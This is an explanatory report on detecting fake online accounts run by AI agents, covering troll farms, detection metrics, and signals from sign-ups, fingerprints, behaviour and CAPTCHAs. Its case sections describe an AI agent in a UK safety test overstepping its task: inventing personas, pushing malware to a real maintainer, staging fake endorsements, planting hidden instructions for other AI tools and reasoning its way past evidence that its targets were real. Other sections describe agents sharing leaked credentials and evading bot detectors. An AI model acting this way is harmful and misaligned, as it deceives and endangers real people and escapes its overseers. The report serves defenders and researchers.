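# Detecting AI agents that pose as real people through fake accounts

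## What has to be detected

A fake account is an online account whose apparent holder does not control it. The apparent holder may be a real person who has nothing to do with the account, or may not exist. *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts* (Overdorf and Schwartz, 2020) bases its definition on these two cases. It cites Facebook's May 2019 report that the company had taken down three billion fake accounts and that fakes made up about five per cent of monthly account activity.

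For most of that history, a person either typed each account's posts or wrote the script that produced them. An AI agent, by contrast, is a language model (the kind of AI that produces text) connected to tools, such as a browser or email, so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. An *agent-run account* is an online account whose actions an AI agent chooses, regardless of who set the agent its task. Defenders who want to find such accounts start with methods and vocabulary developed for human operators and simple programs.

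### Troll farms, sockpuppets and social bots

A *troll farm* is an organisation that pays people to run fake accounts. A *sockpuppet* is one of several accounts that a single operator runs and presents as independent people. A *social bot* is a social media account that software runs wholly or partly. An account can be both a sockpuppet and a social bot, and can also belong to a troll farm.

Writers on the subject often use "sockpuppet" and "bot" loosely. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, note that "sockpuppet" usually implies manual control, yet many authors also use it for automated accounts. "Bot" has an even wider range of meanings. Security specialists long used it for a computer taken over by malware, and others use it for the crawlers that index web pages for search engines. The often-repeated claim that bots produce more than half of all web traffic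 refers mostly to crawlers and similar programs, which never talk to anyone.

The best-known troll farm is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg that operated from 2013 to 2023. A US grand jury indicted it in 2018. The Department of Justice's *Grand Jury Indicts Thirteen Russian Individuals and Three Russian Companies* alleges that the agency employed hundreds of people on an annual budget of millions of dollars, with departments for graphics, search-engine optimisation, information technology and finance. In July 2016, more than 80 employees allegedly worked on its "translator project", which focused on the US population. The defendants allegedly bought server space in the United States to hide their location, and used "stolen or fictitious American identities" to set up hundreds of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and other networks.

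All this work reached a narrow audience. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, cite research finding that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content from the agency's 2016 Twitter operation, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They caution that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the operation may not have failed by the agency's own standards. In their view, the case still illustrates how cost and pace limit an operation that people run by hand.

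Operators of that period had to trade quality against quantity. Overdorf and Schwartz compare bots to a hammer and sockpuppets to a scalpel. Bots are easy to multiply and can swamp a discussion, but they mostly engage other users as a group, and the features of one bot army can reveal others. A sockpuppet can win an individual's trust, but its operator has to keep maintaining it, so the number of convincing sockpuppets depends on how many capable people are available to run them.

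### What an AI agent adds

An AI agent weakens that trade-off. One system can write a biography, obtain a portrait, fill in the registration form, start a conversation, read the reply and change its approach. The Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people to do this work. An agent may also invent people when its task doesn't call for it. The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute describes an agent that did so in July 2026, while the institute was testing it on a cybersecurity exercise. Although nobody had told it to deceive, the agent invented several people and used them to press a real software maintainer to approve malicious code.

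Agents can also work in groups. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a group of agents that have persistent identities and memory, pursue shared objectives while varying tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can operate across platforms. Memory most clearly separates these agents from scripted bots. An agent that stores what it told a contact in March can stay consistent with it in June, and a fake persona is much harder to detect when it never contradicts itself.

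*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a study of African information ecosystems published in October 2026, concludes that the components of fully autonomous swarms are already emerging but that wide deployment remains unproven. The study does not apply the word "swarm" to human operators who use generative AI to manage many accounts. This distinction is useful to defenders because a person may still be running an account full of AI-written posts.

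### Invented people and borrowed names

A *fabricated person* is an invented individual with a name, face or history, whom an operator presents as real. In *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, Dupré (2026) describes an email from a fabricated publicist called June Barton, who offered to introduce Dupré to the founder of a wellness app. Barton's portrait carried the watermark of a website that generates faces. Barton's email domain led to Movchan Agency, a UK public relations company that used a roster of such characters to pitch stories to journalists. The app's founder told Dupré he had not known about the practice.

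In *impersonation of a named person*, the account claims to belong to a specific real person who does not control it. In August 2026, AP's *British leader reportedly exchanged messages with impostor of top White House official* (2026) relayed reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had exchanged messages with someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, until he became suspicious and stopped. AP did not report whether the impostor used AI, but it mentioned an earlier State Department warning about attempts to impersonate the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, with AI. In that case, an impostor had tried to reach at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor.

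The evidence that can settle a case depends on whether the account impersonates a real person or an invented one. The real Susie Wiles can say that an account is not hers. Nobody can do that for June Barton, so anyone who doubts she is real has to show that expected traces of her are missing, for example that no colleague has met her, or find a slip like the watermark.

Neither term covers every false name. Overdorf and Schwartz's definition includes parody accounts and pseudonyms, many of which they defend. A pen name that readers recognise as one does not present an invented person as real.

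### Four questions that are easy to confuse

People who dispute whether an account is "fake" or "a bot" often mix up four questions: whether the claimed identity is false, whether software is choosing the actions, whether several accounts share an operator, and whether the account harms anyone by deceiving them. Answering yes to one does not answer the others.

A false identity may be harmless or even do some good. Overdorf and Schwartz cite satirical accounts, whose readers enjoy the pretence, and members of religious, ethnic and sexual minorities, whose lives can depend on using a pseudonym.

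Software can control an account to different degrees. One user lets a model correct spelling, another has it draft whole posts and chooses which to publish, and a third hands the account to an agent and checks it once a week. Schroeder and colleagues accept that AI tools might help people who lack the time or language skills to take part in civic life, provided their use is clearly disclosed and involves no impersonation. In a 2020 statement quoted by Overdorf and Schwartz, Twitter said of the range between bot and person that "the gradients in between are what matter". Control can also change over time, so a finding about who runs an account holds only for a period. An account may begin as somebody's sockpuppet, become that person's main account, and later be taken over by a hacker who adds it to a bot army. People also pose as AI agents. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated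 Quotes About AI Generated Article* describes Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, where much of the supposed agent activity clearly came from people.

The most careful evidence on shared operators is older. In *An Army of Me*, Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues (2017) studied nine discussion communities and identified 3,656 accounts in 1,623 groups, each apparently run by one person. In one exchange, an account praised a blog as possibly the best it had ever seen, a second account thanked it, and a bystander told the pair to "quit talking to yourself". Many groups were less devious. The study separates "pretenders", which pose as different people, from "non-pretenders", which tend to have similar display names and do not hide the connection. (Kumar and colleagues call both kinds sockpuppets, but only pretenders fit the narrower sense above.) Within pairs, one account supported the other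 in 30 per cent of cases, attacked it in 10 per cent and stayed neutral in the rest. A shared operator is therefore weak evidence of an attempt to fake a consensus.

An AI agent can cause harm without claiming to be human. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the charting software Matplotlib, turned down code from an AI agent because the project was not accepting submissions from agents, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Shambaugh (2026) recounts in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent then wrote and published a personal attack intended to shame him into accepting the code. The post made it fairly clear that its author was presenting itself as an AI, complaining that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". It was harder to establish whether the agent had written the post without human direction,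 and both Axios and 404 Media qualified the claim with "allegedly" or "alleged".

The table sets these cases beside an ordinary user who drafts posts with AI.

| Account | False identity? | Software choosing the actions? | Shared operator? | Deception at someone's cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who posts under their own name and drafts with an AI model | No | No, the person decides what to post | No | No |
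| The declared agent that attacked Shambaugh | No | Reportedly | Not known | No pretence of being human, but harm to a real person |
| The commenter who praised a blog and thanked himself | Yes | No | Yes | Slight: readers saw support that did not exist |
| June Barton | Yes | Not known | Yes, with the rest of the roster | Journalists dealt with a publicist who did not exist |
| The people an agent invented in AISI's test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attempted; a maintainer refused the code |

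A detector that answers one of these questions well can be badly wrong about another. Software that recognises machine-written text might flag the honest user in the top row and miss the commenter who used a fake account to praise himself, because he typed everything himself. Similarly, a law requiring disclosure of AI would cover agent-run accounts but not human-run sockpuppets. The question about harm is the hardest to answer automatically. Overdorf and Schwartz argue that platform data contain no known reliable indicator of a user's intention, and that a classifier's output cannot by itself justify a verdict of malice.

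### Where detectors look, and how to score them

A *signal* is any observable trace that makes one explanation of an account more likely than another. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels at which a detector can look for signals: the single account (its profile and history), the content it posts, and the campaign (a group of accounts). Campaign-level detectors usually look for *coordinated inauthentic behaviour*, Facebook's term for accounts that work together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them. Each level suits some of the four questions better than others. Campaign-level detection is the natural way to find a shared operator, but there is no group to examine when an agent runs one account and writes to one target.

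At every level a detector can make two kinds of mistake, missing fakes and flagging honest people. Suppose that it examines 10,000 accounts and produces these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Honest accounts | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 395 | 9,605 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of examined accounts that are fake (here 500 of 10,000, or 5 per cent). *Recall* is the share of fake accounts that the detector flags (300 of 500, or 60 per cent). *Precision* is the share of flagged accounts that are fake (300 of 395, or 76 per cent). The *false positive rate* is the share of honest accounts that the detector flags (95 of 9,500, or 1 per cent).

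In this example 24 per cent of the flags are wrong, even though the false positive rate is 1 per cent, because that rate is the share of genuine accounts that are flagged. The share of wrong flags rises as fakes become rarer. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not reveal this problem. The detector in the table scores 97 per cent, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 95. According to Xiong and colleagues, this kind of imbalance between genuine and fake accounts is why studies of bot detection report precision and recall, and why accuracy alone is generally not enough.

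Improving precision usually lowers recall, and vice versa. Kumar and colleagues set strict criteria for calling two accounts sockpuppets because they wanted high precision, and they acknowledged that looser criteria might have found more sockpuppets but also produced more false positives. They also had to construct their own *ground truth*, the labels that researchers treat as correct when they train or score a detector. Nobody had marked which of the 2.9 million users in their data were sockpuppets, so they inferred it from shared internet addresses and from the times and places of posts. Such inference can suggest that two accounts have one operator, but it cannot show whether that operator is a person or a program. The most reliable labels for that distinction come from someone who has the agent's own records, as AISI did.

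## Cases on record and the traces they left

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed the best-documented case of an AI agent posing as people. AISI had the agent's own records, and the public part of the deception took place on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and discuss code. Investigators could therefore compare what the agent planned with what its targets saw, which is rarely possible with a fake account.

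### The test and its conditions

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent tries to break into. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. In 10 of those runs, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test, all between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

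Mythos 5 made 43 of the 122 attempts. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) cites Anthropic's count of nine runs, or about one in five, in which the model's actions affected real people or organisations. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and several of the others involved no invented person, so the one-in-five figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 invents people.

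AISI ran the test under unusually permissive conditions. It deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It also didn't tell the agents to stay away from outside systems or to avoid deceiving people. Gooding adds in *UK Cyber Test* that the two most serious Mythos 5 runs started from a faulty prompt, which marked the intended entry point as off limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but some agents went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly.

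### The attempt on myNetwork

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched the public internet for terms from the fictional range, and chance matches led it to two developers who had no connection with AISI. One of them maintained myNetwork, a real program for scanning networks. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* partly attributes the mistake to the developer's email address, which used a domain the agent had already seen in its test environment.

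The agent wrongly concluded that a computer inside the range would automatically download the next version of myNetwork, so malicious code in that version would let the agent in. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker reaches victims through software they already trust.

The agent needed a person's approval to get its code into the program. It studied the developers' public profiles and GitHub activity, collected their email addresses and opened an account called miraholt31. It used the account to submit a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or reject. The change looked like an ordinary bug fix but concealed malware.

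The agent also approached both developers privately under invented names. It sent five file transfers. Two carried malware, and the rest urged the maintainer to accept the change and release it. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. *AI Security Incident Case*, a summary by the security company NSFOCUS, reports that the agent once signed a message to a Danish-speaking maintainer with a Danish name.

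The agent also tried to deceive other software. On a second project by the same developer, it posted a bug report containing hidden instructions for AI coding tools. Willison (2026), who reproduces extracts from AISI's technical report, describes another message that the agent left for the next AI agent to read. In it, the agent imitated an automated notice and falsely claimed that the pull request had been approved and was waiting for someone to merge it.

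A bystander, Sinan Can Demir, raised the alarm. He was a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to improve his portfolio, according to Reuters (2026). He came across the pull request and warned on the project's page that it contained "a hidden malware dropper", a program that installs other malicious software. He had also run the code in an isolated environment, which briefly let the agent execute commands there, but Gooding reports that it retrieved no credentials.

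Replying as miraholt31, the agent insisted that the change was harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the reply: "I don't think your warning is fair." The agent edited its earlier posts, rewrote the history of its code changes and described the malware as an accidental leftover from private testing. It also considered taking on a new identity.

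The agent then joined the discussion from a second account, "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany who used myNetwork, had reviewed the code herself and had found nothing wrong. A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to post Brandt's comment a few minutes after its own rebuttal "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". As miraholt31, it then thanked Brandt for her "independent verification". The blog commenter in Kumar and colleagues' 2017 study had staged much the same exchange between two accounts, but without carefully timing the comments.

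Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to help him check the code that another Anthropic model had written, and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the pull request "for security reasons", and GitHub later suspended the accounts.

Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker until AISI contacted him. He made the right decision about the code without knowing whether Lena Brandt existed or whether a person was typing her comments. He could do this because the agent was asking for approval of something that an outsider could inspect and run. If an agent asks someone for money or a password, that person has nothing comparable to test.

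AISI discovered the incident through network traffic rather than anything about the invented people. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff found the malicious pull request and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages.

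### Invented people, with no sign of a copied one

The technology site tbreak, a secondary source, described the false identities differently. It reported that the models had "created fake profiles of real people" and that Mythos 5 had based its accounts on the people it researched. If so, this case would involve impersonating named people.

AISI's account doesn't support that reading, because it describes the agent researching the project's maintainers and creating fake identities to use on them as separate steps. tbreak appears to have merged the two. The same article also attributes all 122 runs to two models, but there were seven. It credits AISI's reviewers with stopping the code, but the maintainer refused it after Demir's warning. Reuters, which checked its story against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time, treats miraholt31 and Lena Brandt as fake personas and doesn't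 name any real person whom either copied.

On the public evidence, these people were fabricated. As with June Barton, there was no real person to disown the accounts, and a search for stolen photographs or duplicated profiles would have found no original.

### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario. In its reasoning, the agent seemed at some points to recognise that it was on the real internet, but at other points it treated the people it had found as part of the exercise.

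The records were also hard to interpret because Anthropic uses a smaller model to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the smaller model at one point appeared to refuse to continue. It produced text declining to assist with social engineering (deceiving a person into giving access, money, information or approval), then resumed the summary. AISI took this as evidence that Mythos 5's reasoning was deceptive. The evidence is indirect, because the refusal shows how the smaller model classified Mythos 5's plan but doesn't establish what Mythos 5 believed about its targets.

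Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI later examined the question experimentally, with access to the full reasoning, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They went back to the point just before the agent submitted its malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers edited this summary, inserting as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue, with another program simulating the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

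Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions. After about four edits on average, it said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 edits, which gave it information about the victim, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by stating, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid justifications that the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which allowed the model to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call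 this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks is responsible, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check.

These findings make an honest mistake less likely, but they do not establish what the agent "knew" in July. The experiments replayed an edited version of the run, and the researchers had to rely on the model's reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what drives its behaviour. In a separate assessment quoted in Bot Mutiny, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

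### How far the case generalises

Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and disabled safeguards had attacked real targets. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, made a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She worries more about people who deliberately equip agents to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, replied in effect that several developers' agents keep choosing methods that nobody authorised, even though those companies have enormous commercial reasons to prevent it.

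Mitchell's explanation accounts for much of this behavior. Human attackers routinely use social engineering, so a model that learns how hacking works also learns to invent a helpful colleague. The explanation doesn't account for why different models behaved so differently when given the same kind of task. Järviniemi and colleagues placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also recorded intermediate stages, including the creation of a fake identity.

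| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Newer Anthropic models had low rates, but they may have behaved well because they recognised the test. They were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, that is, whether they would behave as intended. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet. Mythos 5's figure is easier to interpret because the model raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2 per cent of its runs.

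When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle. In one run, it had failed to get an email account or pass GitHub's sign-up check. Ordinary registration barriers can therefore stop some attempts that the model would not abandon on its own, at least in simulation. They did not stop the agent in July from opening several accounts.

### Accounts that passed from one agent to another

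Other runs in the July test left evidence of agents communicating across runs, which investigators of human sockpuppets would hardly expect. One Mythos 5 agent exposed a login credential for a GitHub account in a public file. Agents in other runs, which AISI had isolated from one another, found the credential and took over the account. They also used a shared GitHub repository to leave each other working instructions and offers to collaborate. One agent wrote rules to keep the others from using up the limited number of requests GitHub allowed them.

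GitHub eventually suspended the shared account, and a Mythos 5 agent posed as a human in an appeal to the platform's own staff or systems. A reviewer who had only the appeal would have had to judge from its wording whether a wronged customer had written it.

These events also show why it can be hard to tell who runs an account. Several agents controlled the same account at different times, though AISI had given them no common plan and no person had handed the account over. An unchanged login or username would not have shown that the same agent was still in control. However, the agents left a record of their coordination in a public repository, which anyone who found it could read.

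### Kai Gritun and the XZ Utils precedent

An agent can also build an identity without attacking anyone. In February 2026 Nolan Lawson, an engineer at the security company Socket who maintains the database software PouchDB, received an email from "Kai Gritun". The sender introduced itself as "an autonomous AI agent" that could produce working code as well as chat, according to CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026). It also claimed that the open-source project OpenClaw had already accepted at least six of its pull requests, and offered to contribute to other important projects.

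Kai Gritun was more open in the email than on its public profile. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection*, it did not disclose on GitHub or on its commercial website that it was an AI. Maintainers on GitHub saw a contributor with a human-sounding name and a growing record of accepted work. It is debatable whether this amounts to a fabricated person, because there was less invented detail than in the Lena Brandt persona, which had a job, a country and a supposed code review.

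Lawson's email also carried technical traces. It passed SPF and DKIM, two standard checks that help a recipient confirm that a message comes from the domain it claims. These checks concern the sending domain and not the author, so they cannot show whether an agent or a person wrote the email. Its header, the routing information attached to every email, identified the sending machine as "Mac-mini", which fits an agent running on an ordinary home computer but fits a person using one equally well. TechNadu describes the activity as free of human intervention, but the traces it lists cannot show that. The clearest evidence that Kai Gritun was an agent is its own statement.

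Socket was concerned about what it called "reputation farming," in which an account gets contributions accepted across many projects and so gains trust that a later supply-chain attack could exploit. Nobody in these reports accuses Kai Gritun of submitting malicious code.

Maintainers worry about a repeat of the attack on XZ Utils, a data-compression tool that most Linux systems include. From 2021 an account named Jia Tan contributed useful work to the project. In 2022 other accounts, which investigators widely regard as sockpuppets, complained about slow progress and pressed the overstretched maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. Jia Tan gained permission to publish releases and in early 2024 put a backdoor in two of them. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it that March after noticing that remote logins were taking about half a second too long.

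Nobody has publicly identified the people behind Jia Tan, but the pressure on Collin came before AI agents could have sustained it. The operation took more than two years of work. The agent in AISI's test attempted a cruder version in a day and a half and failed, partly because its accounts had no history to make them credible. Kai Gritun was building that kind of history. TechNadu calls the Kai Gritun case only "slightly similar" to the XZ Utils case but notes that an agent can build trust much faster.

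Bystanders exposed both the XZ Utils and myNetwork attacks by examining how the software behaved. Jia Tan's contribution record would have misled anyone who relied on it, because most of the work was real.

### Campaigns that people direct

The agent in AISI's test chose to deceive on its own, while other campaigns begin with an operator who wants fake accounts. Meta removed a network linked to Iran in August 2026, and the New York Times reported in September on campaigns involving Iran, China and Israeli firms.

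Meta counted few accounts, while press reports put the number in the thousands. The figures may differ because they measure different things. A platform's takedown figure covers accounts on its own services that it has linked to one network. A wider estimate can include other platforms, other operators, or accounts that a system could run but has not opened yet.

Neither kind of figure shows how much of the work an agent did. A generated portrait shows only that someone used AI to make it, and a fluent post may show only that someone used AI to write it. To establish that agents ran a whole campaign, an investigator would need records connecting a model's decisions to each stage, from opening accounts and choosing targets to answering replies, which AISI had for July.

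### What exposed each case

The table compares the cases whose exposure is well documented.

| Case | Traces it left | Who could see them | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pull request to myNetwork | Malware in the code; a second account that endorsed the first minutes later; edited posts and rewritten code history | Anyone reading the project's pages at the time; GitHub | Demir inspected the code and ran it in isolation |
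| The same agent, seen from inside AISI | Tor traffic; a transcript that included plans for the fake endorsement | AISI | An alert about the traffic, followed by a review of the transcripts |
| Private messages to the two developers | Invented sender names; malware in two of five file transfers | The recipients and the services that carried the messages; AISI | AISI's review of the run |
| The GitHub account that several agents shared | A public credential; instructions and offers on a shared message board; an appeal from a supposed human | GitHub; anyone who found the public files; AISI | GitHub suspended the account; AISI's review revealed the sharing |
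| Kai Gritun | A record of accepted code with no disclosure of AI; an email header naming a "Mac-mini" | GitHub users saw the record; Lawson saw the email | The agent's own email to Lawson |
| XZ Utils | Accounts pressing for a new maintainer; a backdoor in two releases; slow logins | Readers of the project's mailing list; users of the affected versions | Freund investigated the slow logins |

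## Checking sign-up, device and session data

Anyone who read myNetwork's pages in July could see what miraholt31 and Lena Brandt had written. GitHub could also see data that Demir and the maintainer could not, such as the email address behind each account, the networks it connected from and the software it used. Platforms start collecting such data before an account posts anything, so they usually check it first.

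### From the sign-up form to the first click

A sign-up form typically gives the platform a name, an email address or phone number, and the time of registration. Platforms look for repetition across forms because one form proves little. A troll farm, for example, may register accounts in batches from the same IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) explains that Facebook can easily detect scripted batches by examining the other accounts that came from the same address. VentureBeat (2019) reported that fairly simple models caught millions of accounts at this stage. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Facebook blocks millions of sign-up attempts a day and detects millions more fake accounts, often within minutes of their creation.

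An agent can complete the sign-up form, and it may need only one or two accounts, which leaves no batch of accounts to find. A site can still stop it by requiring something that takes money or effort to obtain, such as a working phone number. For organised operators, that cost is modest. PPC Land, a marketing news site, describes July 2026 research by HUMAN Security on fleets of real and cloud-hosted phones that open accounts and run them until they look established. An operator could start such a fleet with about 5,000 dollars.

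The IP address also shows roughly where a connection comes from and whether it belongs to a home, an office or a data centre. A careless troll farm may run dozens of seemingly unrelated accounts from one office address in the wrong country, which helps explain why the Internet Research Agency allegedly bought server space in the United States. An agent's address depends on where the software runs. An agent on someone's own computer uses that person's address. For *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had six web agents and several older tools visit test websites, and analysed 1,383 visits, including some of their own. Data centres accounted for 88 per cent of the addresses that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent used. The figure was 1 or 2 per cent for the cloud versions of two other agents, Browser Use and Skyvern, because both services route traffic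 through home connections.

Once a page loads, the browser reveals details such as screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The first message of an encrypted connection also lists the options that the visitor's software supports. Together these details form a *fingerprint*. In a troll farm, many accounts may share the same few machines, or an account that claims to be in Texas may use a computer set to St Petersburg time. Cloud agents tend to run on identical rented machines, which can have unusual specifications. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always used the same odd screen size and reported 13 processor cores. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) separately found the same two values. An agent that uses its user's own copy of Chrome is much harder to detect. Several products offer a "stealth" mode, but Fayolle and colleagues found that these modes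 often made an agent easier to detect, because the altered details no longer matched the rest.

The same study tested how well each kind of evidence identified the visitor, choosing between a person and the various tools:

| Evidence | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Opening message of the encrypted connection | 45% |
| Network address | 60% |
| Both of these | 81% |
| Browser details | 93% |
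| All three | 99% |

The last figure is probably too optimistic for a real platform. The human data came from the researchers themselves, using two Linux laptops, and they trained and tested the classifier on the same machines. A real platform has to recognise honest visitors on any device.

Most of this evidence is missing when an agent uses a platform's programming interface (API), which lets software send requests without opening a page. The platform still has the IP address, the account's credentials and the timing of the requests, but not the screen size, fonts or mouse movements. Their absence isn't suspicious on GitHub, where honest developers automate their work all the time.

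### How agents click and type

Data on the rhythm of a session becomes available last. It is little use for exposing a troll farm, since a real person is typing, although similar habits in several accounts may suggest a shared operator. It is more useful for detecting agents, and in 2026 researchers published several studies of how agents browse.

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and replying on a forum. They ran seven agents about 1,000 times each and recruited 56 students, who produced 546 usable runs. The students moved the mouse in continuous curves, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked. Some agents pasted whole answers into a field, and others typed with gaps under ten milliseconds between keys, far faster and more evenly than any student. ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac while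 pasting with a keyboard shortcut that Macs don't use.

A classifier trained on such behaviour sorted the runs into eight groups, one for each of the seven agents and one for people, with precision and recall of 99.9 per cent. With browser details alone, precision was 88 per cent and recall was 84 per cent. Combining behaviour and browser details removed the remaining errors. In live use, the combined classifier needed about a minute of activity to reach its best performance.

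When Wang and colleagues trained the behavioural classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, recall fell to between 70 and 84 per cent. Adding browser details brought recall back to at least 94 per cent, but partly because the agents were still running on the same machines. The final test also included only about 110 human runs. A detector that wrongly flags nearly 3 per cent of people, or nearly 30 million on a network with a billion users, could still get all of those runs right by luck.

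*Whose Agent Are You?*, also from 2026, supports the basic finding. It reports that behaviour could distinguish agents whose network fingerprints looked alike. In one test, a button appeared only when the mouse hovered over a panel, and just two of the agents clicked it.

Older detectors can miss AI agents because they classify every session as either a person or a conventional bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude controlled Chrome through Playwright, a common browser automation tool, and tested four such detectors on them. Three classed between 30 and 39 per cent of the sessions as human. The fourth caught every agent, but through features that the researchers consider coincidental. Detectors retrained with "agent" as a third category recognised every agent session in all 30 test runs.

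This perfect score comes from narrow data, since all the agent sessions used one model and one automation tool. The human recordings came from people solving visual puzzles, who had no reason to type or scroll, though removing the features that reflected this difference didn't change the result. The detectors relied on the way the automation tool, Playwright, produces clicks and mouse movements, so an agent that controls the browser differently might escape them. They didn't need the pauses while the model decided what to do, which Choudhary and colleagues had expected to reveal the agents. In *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) built an agent specifically to evade such defences, and it got through 89 per cent of the time on a benchmark of 80 tasks.

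Behaviour can also help identify the model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon, then trained a classifier to identify each model from its actions and timing. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 45 to 96 per cent depending on the model and the task, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. It did little better than chance when they used different software to connect the models to the browser, but training on both kinds of software restored most of its accuracy. Identifying the model would still not identify the operator, because huge numbers of unrelated customers use the same model.

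None of this shows that an account is fake, either. An agent that books a flight at someone's request may produce the same clicks as one whose operator has given it a false name.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that people are meant to pass and software is meant to fail. Some show a puzzle, while others score the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background. CAPTCHAs have never done much to stop troll farms, whose staff can solve them, and bot operators have long paid workers to solve them too.

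Agents can now pass many of these checks unaided. In early 2026, Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents and a set of conventional automation tools against two CAPTCHA systems and other common defences. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence when running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 model. Three of the six solved the harder CAPTCHA, which defeated all the conventional tools. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which works in the background, let through even ordinary automated browsers. ChatGPT Agent solved both CAPTCHAs but got stuck on a separate check by Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic.

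Newer models have since replaced the ones in that test, so the failures probably overstate how much protection a CAPTCHA gives today. The tests still stop some attempts, as when GitHub's sign-up check blocked a simulated run of Mythos 5. Commercial filters have gaps as well. Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, and these fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. (Some agents now sign their traffic cryptographically, but an agent that wants to deceive can simply leave the signature out.)

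### Why anonymous traffic proves little

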